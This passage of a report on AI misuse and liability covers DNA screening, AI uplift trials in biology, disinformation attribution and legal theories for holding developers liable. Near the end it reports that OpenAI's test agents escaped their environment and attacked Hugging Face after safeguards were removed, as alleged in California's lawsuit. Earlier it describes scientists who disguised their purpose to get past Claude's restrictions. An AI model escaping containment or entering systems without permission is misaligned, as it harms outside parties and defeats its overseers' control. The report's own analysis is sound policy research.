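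- They must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The eight-year minimum for keeping supplier records would matter in a long investigation. A supplier's records would have lasted for nearly all of the anthrax inquiry, while an AI provider's logs, under the usual 30-day limit, would have been deleted before most of it took place.

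The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market. The House bill was introduced on 31 August and was still in committee when PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) recorded its progress.

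Critics found other gaps, 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves shorter orders unchecked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules apply only in the United States and that many older benchtop machines are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not require it. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted whether the standards agency that must run the system would get enough money.

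Other governments have moved in the same direction. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories. That would work best for large exporters, since a small supplier with no American customers would lose no sales by ignoring the rules.

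Screening also works only if the attacker needs synthetic DNA. Both American attacks used natural strains, so DNA screening would have stopped neither. Customer checks are meant to let qualified scientists through, and if the FBI was right about Ivins, the anthrax attacker was a qualified scientist with a legitimate reason to handle anthrax.

### When the researcher is known but the purpose is not

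AI providers face a similar problem. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers cases in which people tried to use Claude for biological research the company considered dangerous. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes scientists who got around the company's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. In May, one asked Claude to help write a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus.

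Anthropic banned the accounts but withheld the names of the researchers and their institutions, partly because it was unsure what they intended. It seems to have traced the accounts to real scientists without being able to show that any of them had done wrong. Research on a virus is dual-use, meaning that it can help make either a vaccine or a weapon, and a scientist might hide the purpose of legitimate work just to get past a filter. A company can refuse to help on suspicion, but a prosecutor would need proof of intent.

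### The case for acting before an attack

The argument for upstream controls is stronger for biological attacks than for fraud, because a bank can refund a stolen payment but nobody can reverse a death or recall a contagious virus. By the severity calculation used earlier for capability-based rules, a large enough expected harm justifies controls even where tracing works well. The anthrax investigation also took far too long to have prevented a second attack, had the sender planned one.

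The American precedents do not quite fit the idea of an attacker whom no punishment deters. The Oregon cult worked in a hidden laboratory and the anthrax letters were anonymous, which suggests that the people responsible wanted to avoid being caught. Better attribution might deter people like them. But two old cases are weak evidence about who would attempt a pandemic, and an attacker who doesn't fear prison would also have reason to work in secret, to gain time to finish.

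The shortage of precedents also weakens the case for controls. The severity calculation depends on the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, which nobody can estimate from so few events. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural epidemic even if no attack ever came, while a restriction on biology research hinders that research every year.

### How much AI helps beginners

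Restricting AI models prevents attacks only if the models would have made a difference. Two trials published in February 2026 point in different directions.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people without expertise on biology problems solvable at a computer. Some had access to language models and others had only the internet. The models raised average accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The exception was a long written task, on which the group without AI did about as well (0.58, against 0.53 with AI). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect that this removed the need to search for it. AI may therefore help beginners mostly by finding the right information, which would make it less useful to those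 who already have it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial with 153 beginners in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks, they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use language models as well as the internet. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without it completed the core of the process. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

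The results are compatible, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. A beginner can follow correct instructions and still contaminate a sample. The laboratory trial is closer to what an attacker would have to do, so it is the better evidence against claims that AI helps beginners a lot. But it was too small to rule out a modest effect. The percentages correspond to four successes in one group and five in the other. If AI had doubled successes from five to ten, a trial of that size would probably still have found no significant difference.

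The models have also improved since the participants used them in mid-2025. Both trials studied beginners, whereas the scientists whose accounts Anthropic banned already had training. Trained biologists need less help with technique and might gain more from AI that can plan experiments or design sequences, a possible benefit that neither trial measured.

This uncertainty affects some upstream controls more than others. If AI adds little, restricting models will prevent few attacks, however hard the attackers are to trace. The value of DNA screening depends less on how much AI adds, because a supplier can stop a dangerous order whether the customer learned what to ask for from a chatbot or a textbook. Screening also leaves a record of the customer's name. For an attacker who uses a natural strain, the equivalent safeguard is a check by whoever stores or sells the organism, such as the commercial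 supplier in the Oregon case or the army at Fort Detrick.

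## Disinformation

Disinformation is false or misleading material spread to deceive. Investigators may try to establish who made it, which network of accounts, websites or phone lines spread it, and whether it changed anyone's beliefs or vote. The evidence they need depends on their purpose. A platform can remove a network of fake accounts without knowing who runs it, but a prosecutor must identify a person. Anyone who says that a campaign swung an election needs evidence of its effect, which is the hardest kind to get. Effects are easier to show in fraud, where the victim can point to missing money, than in an election, where a voter who stayed at home may have had several reasons.

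### How investigators attribute a campaign

Researchers often recognise a campaign by its resemblance to earlier ones. In August 2026, accounts on X spread four false stories about the Baltic states. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) linked the stories to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that researchers at Clemson University have monitored since the end of 2023. Researchers had already connected some of the accounts to the operation, and the posts copied the websites and logos of respected news outlets, as the operation usually does. Its web infrastructure also has ties to people and organisations from an older disinformation project led by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. Storm-1516 has been publicly attributed to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

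This attribution depends on two inferences being right, one linking the posts to the operation and the other linking the operation to the GRU. The copied logos are the weakest evidence, because anyone can imitate them.

Payments and internal documents can reveal who gave the orders. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 web domains used by Doppelganger, another Russian campaign that imitated news sites. It also published planning papers from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that worked on the campaign. AI providers can add evidence from their own logs, as OpenAI did when it matched text from its models to posts by the Rybar network.

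Companies usually use words such as "likely" to express their confidence, while American intelligence agencies grade theirs as low, moderate or high. In January 2017, the agencies reported that Vladimir Putin had tried to improve Donald Trump's chances in the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in that judgement, but the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. The agencies did not assess whether the Russian campaign had affected the result.

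The public often cannot check such judgements. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that two Democratic members of the congressional intelligence committees, relying on a classified report, accused Russia of trying to discredit candidates in the November midterm elections. But outside researchers had separately found Russian networks at work, which makes the accusation more credible.

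### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to "save" their vote for November, although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American telephone companies, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how the political consultant Steve Kramer organised the calls.

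Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. The day before the calls, he emailed the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, who made the recording with ElevenLabs software and sent it back the same day. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. Kramer wanted the calls to appear to come from someone in the campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot, so he found its treasurer's phone number in public election filings. He gave the number, the recording and a list of voters to the company Voice Broadcasting, which made 9,581 calls that Sunday evening.

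Investigators traced the calls like this:

1. The treasurer received a series of calls from confused voters that evening and complained to the state attorney general's office the next morning.
2. The Industry Traceback Group, a telephone industry body with an official role in tracing illegal calls, found that Lingo Telecom was the first carrier to handle a number of them.
3. Lingo said that it had received the calls from a customer, Life Corporation.
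4. Life said that Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, had used its equipment.
5. Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer, and subpoenas produced his emailed instructions.

Life answered its subpoena on 7 February, so investigators seem to have had Kramer's name within 17 days of the calls. He had told the magician that nobody could trace the call because it displayed a false number. The number misled voters, but each company still knew which customer had sent it the calls. On 23 February, the magician told the press about Kramer, who publicly accepted responsibility three days later.

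The security company Pindrop separately concluded that ElevenLabs' software had generated the voice. That helped show AI's role in the calls, but the telephone records led to Kramer without help from ElevenLabs.

The case also exposed a weakness in the American system for verifying caller ID. The carrier that puts a call on the network signs it with one of three grades. An A means the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not verified the number, and a C means it has no relationship with the caller. According to the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo gave 3,978 of the calls an A. It relied on its past research on Life, 16 years of business with the company, and Life's assurance that it had checked its own customers' numbers. Lingo did not check for itself whether the caller had any right to the treasurer's number.

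Carriers typically give a C rating to calls that arrive through an international gateway. If Margaret's caller rang from abroad, investigators might trace the call to the gateway and then depend on a foreign carrier for information. Kramer was much easier to trace because he hired an American company and sent it instructions by email.

### Identified, fined and acquitted

Although investigators had identified Kramer and he had admitted organising the calls, the cases against him ended very differently.

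| Party | Proceeding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kramer | State criminal trial | Acquitted on all 22 charges, June 2025 |
| Kramer | FCC fine | $6 million, which he refuses to pay |
| Kramer | Civil suit by voters and the League of Women Voters | $22,500 in damages and a nationwide ban on similar calls, November 2025 |
| Lingo Telecom | FCC investigation | Agreed to pay $1 million and tighten its checks |
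| Life and Voice Broadcasting | The same civil suit | Settled |

At the criminal trial, Kramer said he had wanted to warn the country about AI. As Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls*, the defence argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the national party had not sanctioned, was a meaningless straw poll. It also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, since the message did not name Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. The jury apparently accepted these arguments. Better tracing would not have changed the verdict, because the dispute was over whether Kramer's conduct was a crime under those laws.

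The FCC had an easier case to make because it did not have to prove that the calls had kept any voter at home. The law it enforces forbids using false caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, regardless of the call's content or whether anyone believes it. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious.

The government may have to go to court to collect Kramer's fine. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held that such fines are not binding until the Justice Department wins a jury trial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The department has five years from the FCC's order to sue. The ruling concerned telephone companies, but if the same rules apply to Kramer, the government has until September 2029 to sue him and would have to prove its case from the beginning.

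According to the League of Women Voters, the court in the civil suit ruled for the plaintiffs on all four claims, two federal and two state. Kramer never appeared, so the court entered a default judgment without hearing the arguments that had worked for him at the criminal trial. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he told the Associated Press he would not pay these damages either. The ban may matter more than the money, because a court can punish someone who violates an injunction.

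### An operation that survived exposure

Public attribution may have little effect on a foreign operation with state support. Researchers gave one such operation the name Storm-1516 in September 2024 and have since linked it to interference in elections in countries including Germany, France, Moldova and Armenia.

Governments have punished some of the people who allegedly direct such operations. Willkie's *UK and EU impose joint sanctions targeting Russian cyber networks* (2026) describes how Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations on 13 July 2026 in a joint package with the European Union. The targets included three senior GRU figures, and the reasons included election interference and disinformation. Storm-1516's campaign against the Baltic states began 17 days later.

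Storm-1516 was still active in October. On the 20th, videos on X baselessly accused a Democratic politician in Texas of sexual assault, and one post received more than 1.3 million views. Researchers from Clemson and two security companies attributed the videos to Storm-1516.

Exposing the operation may still have helped. Platforms can remove known accounts, and journalists who recognise the operation's methods can warn readers sooner. Nobody knows how much more the operation would have done had it not been exposed. But its operators can easily open new accounts and copy another news site, and they are as hard to bring to court as the officers charged over Olympic Destroyer.

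### Romania's annulled election

Romania acted on a much less settled attribution. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had trailed far behind in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23 per cent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 4 December, the president declassified intelligence documents that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, including payments to people who promoted him. The documents compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere, but the published material did not prove that Russia had directed it. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

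The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop then reported that the National Liberal Party, which was in government, had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up benefiting Georgescu. If so, some of the activity that looked like foreign interference had a domestic source. Russia could still have been responsible for other parts of the activity, or have amplified what Romanians started.

In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone. It also noted the difficulty of proving that an online campaign changed a result. Romania had some evidence about the network from the documents, but who had made it was disputed and nobody had measured its effect. Annulment also cancelled more than nine million votes, so much of the harm fell on people who had done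 nothing wrong. Romania held a new election in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred from standing.

### Views, beliefs and votes

View counts are a poor measure of how many people a campaign reaches. Before the 2026 midterms, a Russian network called Matryoshka posted AI-generated videos in which celebrities such as Robert De Niro and Cher seemed to tell Americans not to vote for Democrats. A Bloomberg investigation cited by Meduza found that fake engagement had inflated the videos' view counts. A clip could gain up to 200,000 views in its first hour and none afterward, with almost no likes or reposts. So the 1.3 million views of the Storm-1516 post do not show that 1.3 million people watched it.

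AI companies have tried to measure reach more carefully. In its first report on influence operations, in May 2024, OpenAI rated five campaigns on a six-point scale. A campaign scores 1 if its material stays in one community on one platform, and can score 6 if it prompts a government response or a call for violence. None scored above 2. In October 2024, after disrupting more than 20 operations of various kinds that year, the company said it had seen no evidence of AI helping them build viral audiences. The models have improved a great deal since then, and OpenAI can assess only the campaigns it finds.

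Even an accurate count of viewers would not show how many changed their minds. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 American election. They linked survey answers from about 1,500 users to the posts those users could have seen. One per cent of the users, most of whom already identified strongly as Republicans, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. It covered only one platform, and it could have missed an effect large enough to matter in a very close race.

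Experiments give more reason for concern, because AI-generated content can be as effective in them as human-written content (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But participants in an experiment read what the researchers give them. A real campaign first has to get people's attention, and the Matryoshka videos seem to have largely failed at that.

In his defence, Kramer denied that his call had reduced turnout and noted that Biden had easily won the primary as a write-in candidate, Fortune (2024) reported. Biden's large victory does not show that everyone ignored the call. If one in 20 calls had kept a voter at home, about 480 people would not have voted, with no visible change in the result.

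### When misleading speech is legal

Even if investigators could trace every fake video to its maker, US courts could often do nothing, because the First Amendment protects a great deal of false speech. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. Governments can still punish narrower kinds of falsehood, such as fraud and defamation.

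More than half of American states have passed laws that ban deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts have blocked two of them, California's in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) and Hawaii's in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (January 2026). The courts reasoned that laws this broad could discourage parody and satire, which the Constitution protects.

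Tracing was not an issue in either case. Christopher Kohls had openly published a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, and the Babylon Bee is a well-known satirical website. Both sued to challenge the laws. The difficulty was writing a rule that covers deception but not jokes. Curl and Rozenshtein add that it is extraordinarily hard to define "false" or "misleading" objectively and apolitically, and a government that tried could use the definition against its critics.

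The FCC's case against Kramer avoided most of this difficulty because it concerned a false telephone number. Rules about how people deliver a message are easier to defend than rules about whether it is true, but they cover fewer cases. Kramer would not have broken the caller ID law if he had posted the recording online.

The free-speech objection applies equally to controls on models. Kohls's parody and Kramer's robocall both required a convincing imitation of a politician's voice, so a model that refused to produce one would have blocked both. A consent check, which might help against voice-cloning fraud, would also block parody, since few politicians will consent to being mocked. A company may refuse such requests, because the First Amendment restricts the government and not private firms, but a law that forced every company to refuse them would probably face the same challenge as California's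 law. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that strict rules on content could make models avoid sensitive subjects, leaving them less useful for teaching and research.

It is also hard to show that such a control would prevent enough harm to justify its burdens. The comparison used earlier for capability-based rules requires an estimate of the yearly harm, H. Victims' losses provide at least a partial measure of H for fraud, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many votes or beliefs a year's disinformation campaigns change. Neither supporters nor opponents of controls can therefore settle the matter with this comparison. The case is stronger for narrow rules against specific deceptions, such as false information about when or how to vote, which have little legitimate use outside satire.

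### When real recordings are dismissed as fake

The more people know about deepfakes, the easier it is to deny that something is real. Curl and Rozenshtein call this the "liar's dividend", an established term for the benefit dishonest people get from public doubt about evidence. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at an airport near Detroit. The crowd was real, and reporters and thousands of supporters had been there. A secret recording of a private conversation would be much harder to prove genuine, because there might be no independent witnesses.

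In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether such denials work. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial increased support for the politician when the report was in writing but made little difference when it was on video. The researchers ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video became common, so people may now be more willing to doubt video too.

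Detectors can make it easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Suppose a politician runs a genuine recording through five detectors, each of which wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings. If their errors are independent, there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one will flag the recording as fake, and the politician can publish that result and omit the others. Signed metadata from the original camera would be better evidence, but many genuine recordings have none.

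Public warnings about disinformation carry a similar risk. A government that exposes a fake video helps people to reject it, but frequent warnings may also teach them to distrust genuine videos. Warnings can also give a campaign attention that it failed to win on its own. Internal documents from the Social Design Agency show that it counted Western reports about Doppelganger as evidence of its success.

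## Holding someone other than the wrongdoer liable

When nobody can find the person behind a fraud or a fake video, the law can instead hold a company responsible if that person used its services. Lawmakers can require the company to prevent such harm or pay for it, as Britain does when it makes banks refund fraud victims. A victim can also sue the company under the ordinary rules on negligence, defective products or accomplices. Models by Shavell and by Hay and Spier explain why holding the company liable may be good policy when wrongdoers cannot pay. But a court must also decide whether the company caused the harm and how far it should be responsible for someone else's crime.

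### Companies as gatekeepers

*Gatekeepers* (1986), by the law professor Reinier Kraakman, examines when to penalise a private party for failing to stop someone else's misconduct. These gatekeepers can prevent a wrong by refusing to cooperate, as when an accountant refuses to approve false accounts. Penalising them makes sense when the misconduct is serious, penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it, and the gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it. They must also be able to detect it at reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even though wrongdoers would rather deal with someone less careful.

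Penalties deter wrongdoers only weakly when they are hard to trace. A bank that owes no refund also loses little when a customer sends her savings to a thief. Possible gatekeepers, such as banks, differ mainly in what they can detect and how easily a wrongdoer can do without them.

| Gatekeeper | What it can notice | How a wrongdoer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | A large payment to an unfamiliar account, or several victims paying the same one | Take payment in cryptocurrency |
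| Telephone carrier | A customer who displays someone else's number | Call through a foreign carrier |
| DNA supplier | An order that matches a dangerous organism, and who placed it | Use a natural strain, or a supplier that does not screen |
| Platform | Accounts that behave alike, or copies of known fakes | Open new accounts or move to another platform |
| Model provider | Suspicious requests and the account behind them | Run an open-weight model, or split the work into innocent-looking tasks |

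Banks come closest to meeting the conditions in cases of ordinary fraud, because most thieves need a way to get paid. DNA suppliers also do well, because hardly anyone needs the genes of a dangerous virus, so suppliers have few customers to question. Model providers can rarely tell a fraudster's request from an honest one. They are better gatekeepers for dangerous tasks that no freely available model can do.

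Platforms can recognise accounts that work together, but they cannot easily tell a lie from satire. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, protects them from most claims over what their users post. Congress can still give them specific duties. As Curl and Rozenshtein note, the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes platforms remove intimate deepfakes once someone notifies them, which helps the victim even if nobody learns who posted the images.

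Gatekeepers who must pay for every wrong they miss may become too cautious. Suppose a provider earns $100 a year from a customer and would owe $100,000 if that customer committed fraud. It would expect to lose money on anyone with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of committing fraud, so it would turn away a group of customers even if 998 of every 1,000 were honest. A duty to follow set procedures, such as identity checks, reduces this problem, because a provider that has followed them owes nothing for the frauds it misses.

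### When someone else's crime breaks the link

A victim who sues a company for negligence must show that the company was careless, that the harm would not have happened without that carelessness, and that the connection between the two is close enough to make the company legally responsible. Another person's deliberate crime can break that connection.

Fertiliser was the main ingredient of the bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Victims sued the company they believed had made the fertiliser, but in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, partly because the bombers' crime had broken the chain of causation.

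A company's conduct can still count as a legal cause of the harm from someone else's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), a man bought a woman's work address from an online information broker and killed her as she left work. New Hampshire's Supreme Court held that the broker had a duty to take reasonable care because stalking is a foreseeable result of selling such information to a stranger.

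A voice-cloning company that never asks for proof of consent resembles the broker, since impersonation is the obvious danger of its service. A developer whose chatbot wrote a fraudster a polite letter about an unpaid invoice is closer to the fertiliser company. A developer that publishes safety test results showing that its model can help hackers will struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen hacking. This gives developers a reason not to run such tests unless the law requires them.

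Jurors may be readier to blame AI and its makers than these precedents suggest. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 on average and the user's at 42. In a second experiment, participants who read that the user had specifically asked for the hacking rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62. When the researchers added the developer to the story, participants rated its causal role highly despite its distance from the theft, and they held the user less responsible than before. However, the stories stated exactly what everyone had done, which Margaret could not prove to a jury with the same certainty.

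### When nobody knows whose product it was

Courts have occasionally let victims sue without proving whose product hurt them. The best-known case concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Judith Sindell blamed her illness on the DES her mother had taken. About 200 companies had made the drug, and after so many years she could not show which one had made her mother's pills.

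In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let the plaintiff sue manufacturers that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would owe a share of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills that caused her injury.

This rule, market-share liability, works fairly well for DES because the companies used the same formula. A company that sold 20 per cent of the drug probably caused about 20 per cent of the injuries, so over many cases it would pay for roughly the amount of harm it caused.

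Market share is a much worse guide to the harm AI models do. Suppose the customers of two voice-cloning companies cause $10 million in fraud losses between them. One company has 80 per cent of the market but checks for consent, so it accounts for only 10 per cent of the losses. The other has 20 per cent of the market, checks nothing and accounts for the remaining 90 per cent. Market-share liability would charge the careful company $8 million for $1 million of harm, and the careless one $2 million for $9 million. Open-weight models make the calculation harder, because download counts don't measure how much people use a model or what they use it for.

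For similar reasons, New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). Handguns are not identical, and their makers had not all marketed them in the same way.

Under a narrower rule, a court could presume that one of a few companies had produced Margaret's voicemail, and let each clear itself by showing that the recording lacked its watermark or matched none of its stored outputs. Companies would then have a reason to add watermarks and keep records. But if the voice really came from an open-weight model, a company with poor records would pay for a fraud it had nothing to do with.

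### Suppliers as accomplices

Another route is to treat the supplier as an accomplice to the user's wrong. The US Supreme Court has unanimously rejected three attempts to do this since 2023.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of Nawras Alassaf, who died in an Islamic State attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, sued Twitter and other technology companies under a statute that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to international terrorism. According to SCOTUSblog, the family argued that the companies knew how much their platforms helped the group and failed to keep its content off them. The U.S. Supreme Court read the statute as requiring "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Creating a platform that terrorists also use does not meet that standard, and neither does selling mobile phones. Courthouse News reported that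 the more remote the connection to the attack, the more evidence of intentional help a claimant needs.

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over guns that dealers had sold to traffickers. A federal statute bars most lawsuits against gun makers. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) explains that the statute makes an exception if the company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing firearms and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided the dealers' illegal sales, but the Supreme Court found its allegations inadequate in June 2025. The law firm Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025) summarises the ruling as saying that a merchant does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will misuse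 its goods.

*Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) reports that one justice also objected that Mexico had not identified the dealers who supposedly broke the law. This matters for AI because a developer can be an accomplice only to someone else's wrongdoing. A claimant who cannot identify the user, or at least a specific crime, may find it harder to show that the developer was an accomplice than that it was careless.

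In the third case, Sony and other music copyright owners sued the internet provider Cox over its subscribers' infringement. A monitoring company had sent Cox more than 160,000 notices linking subscribers to suspected violations (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, 2026). A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion. In March 2026, the Court held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A claimant can show this intent by proving that the provider actively encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026). Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) concludes that the majority seemingly abandoned an older test, under which a provider could be liable if it knew about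 the infringement and materially contributed to it.

If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, a provider will not become an accomplice to fraud merely for being slow to ban accounts that its classifiers have flagged as suspicious. Someone who sells a model to criminals as a tool for writing phishing emails still could. But such sellers have good reason to hide, so the suppliers most exposed to accomplice liability under these rulings are also the hardest to find.

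The cases do not rule out every claim against an AI developer. In each, the court interpreted a particular body of law. Akerman's *Social Media Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting ISIS* notes that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the *Taamneh* decision narrow. In *Cox*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but argued for keeping other forms of liability for users' acts, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). A claim that the developer was itself negligent, or sold a defective product, does not depend on the developer being anyone's accomplice.

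Legislatures can also impose duties by statute. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from AI imitation, makes people liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission. This resembles the Court's idea of a service tailored to wrongdoing. The Act would probably not cover a general voice tool with many honest customers.

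### European product liability

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier to sue the makers of software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats AI systems as products. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

Evidence about an AI system is usually in its maker's hands, so the directive includes several aids for claimants:

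- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets.
- If the maker fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it.
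- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The maker can rebut all of these presumptions, but it cannot reduce what it owes the victim by pointing to a third party who also contributed to the damage, such as a hacker who exploited a flaw in the product. European law is therefore stricter on makers than American law when the harm involves a third party's crime, provided the product was already defective.

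The directive also shifts liability to parties within the victim's reach. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If the victim can find no such party, a distributor can become liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

The directive would not help Margaret even if she lived in Paris. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not money that a fraudster persuades someone to send. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include some open-weight models. Above all, a claimant needs a defendant before asking a court for disclosure, so someone who does not know which company's model made a voice cannot use the directive to search every company's records.

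The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have eased claims based on fault, partly by letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national law still largely governs claims based on fault.

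Liability under national rules is especially uncertain when a model crosses borders. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) gives the example of a firm in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a court can fairly easily hold the local firm responsible, but it is unsettled whether the American company would share the liability.

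### Proving which model was involved

Successful claims against developers are likely to come from cases where investigators already know who the user was. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, partly over a shooting at Florida State University in which a student killed two people and wounded six. Court documents revealed more than 270 messages between the gunman and ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Florida therefore knows which company's model he used, though it still has to prove its legal claims.

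A family that blames a chatbot for a suicide can often identify the chatbot, because the conversations may be on the dead person's phone. In such cases, holding someone other than the wrongdoer liable gives victims a second party to pursue. It does little for victims who cannot identify the wrongdoer, because identifying the model often requires the same evidence as identifying its user.

Stricter liability does not remove this difficulty. If developers had to pay for all harm their models caused, whether or not they had been careless, Margaret would not have to argue over consent checks, but she would still have to find the right company.

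### California's case against OpenAI

OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face during a test, so there is no such uncertainty about it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco. The state alleges that they broke its Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety, and that their risky practices are a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares.

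*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state accuses the company of removing safeguards from models during experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, missing obvious signs that agents had escaped their test environment. No outside criminal was involved whose act could break the chain of causation.

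Under AB 316, a Californian law, a defendant such as OpenAI cannot argue in its defence that its AI agents acted on their own. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, cited this law when it sued OpenAI in September over the same attack. The group wants a court to ban OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. OpenAI called that case "completely without merit".

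In response to the state's suit, OpenAI said Bonta seemed to be singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had added, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Similar incidents at other companies do not show that OpenAI took reasonable care, though they may help it argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

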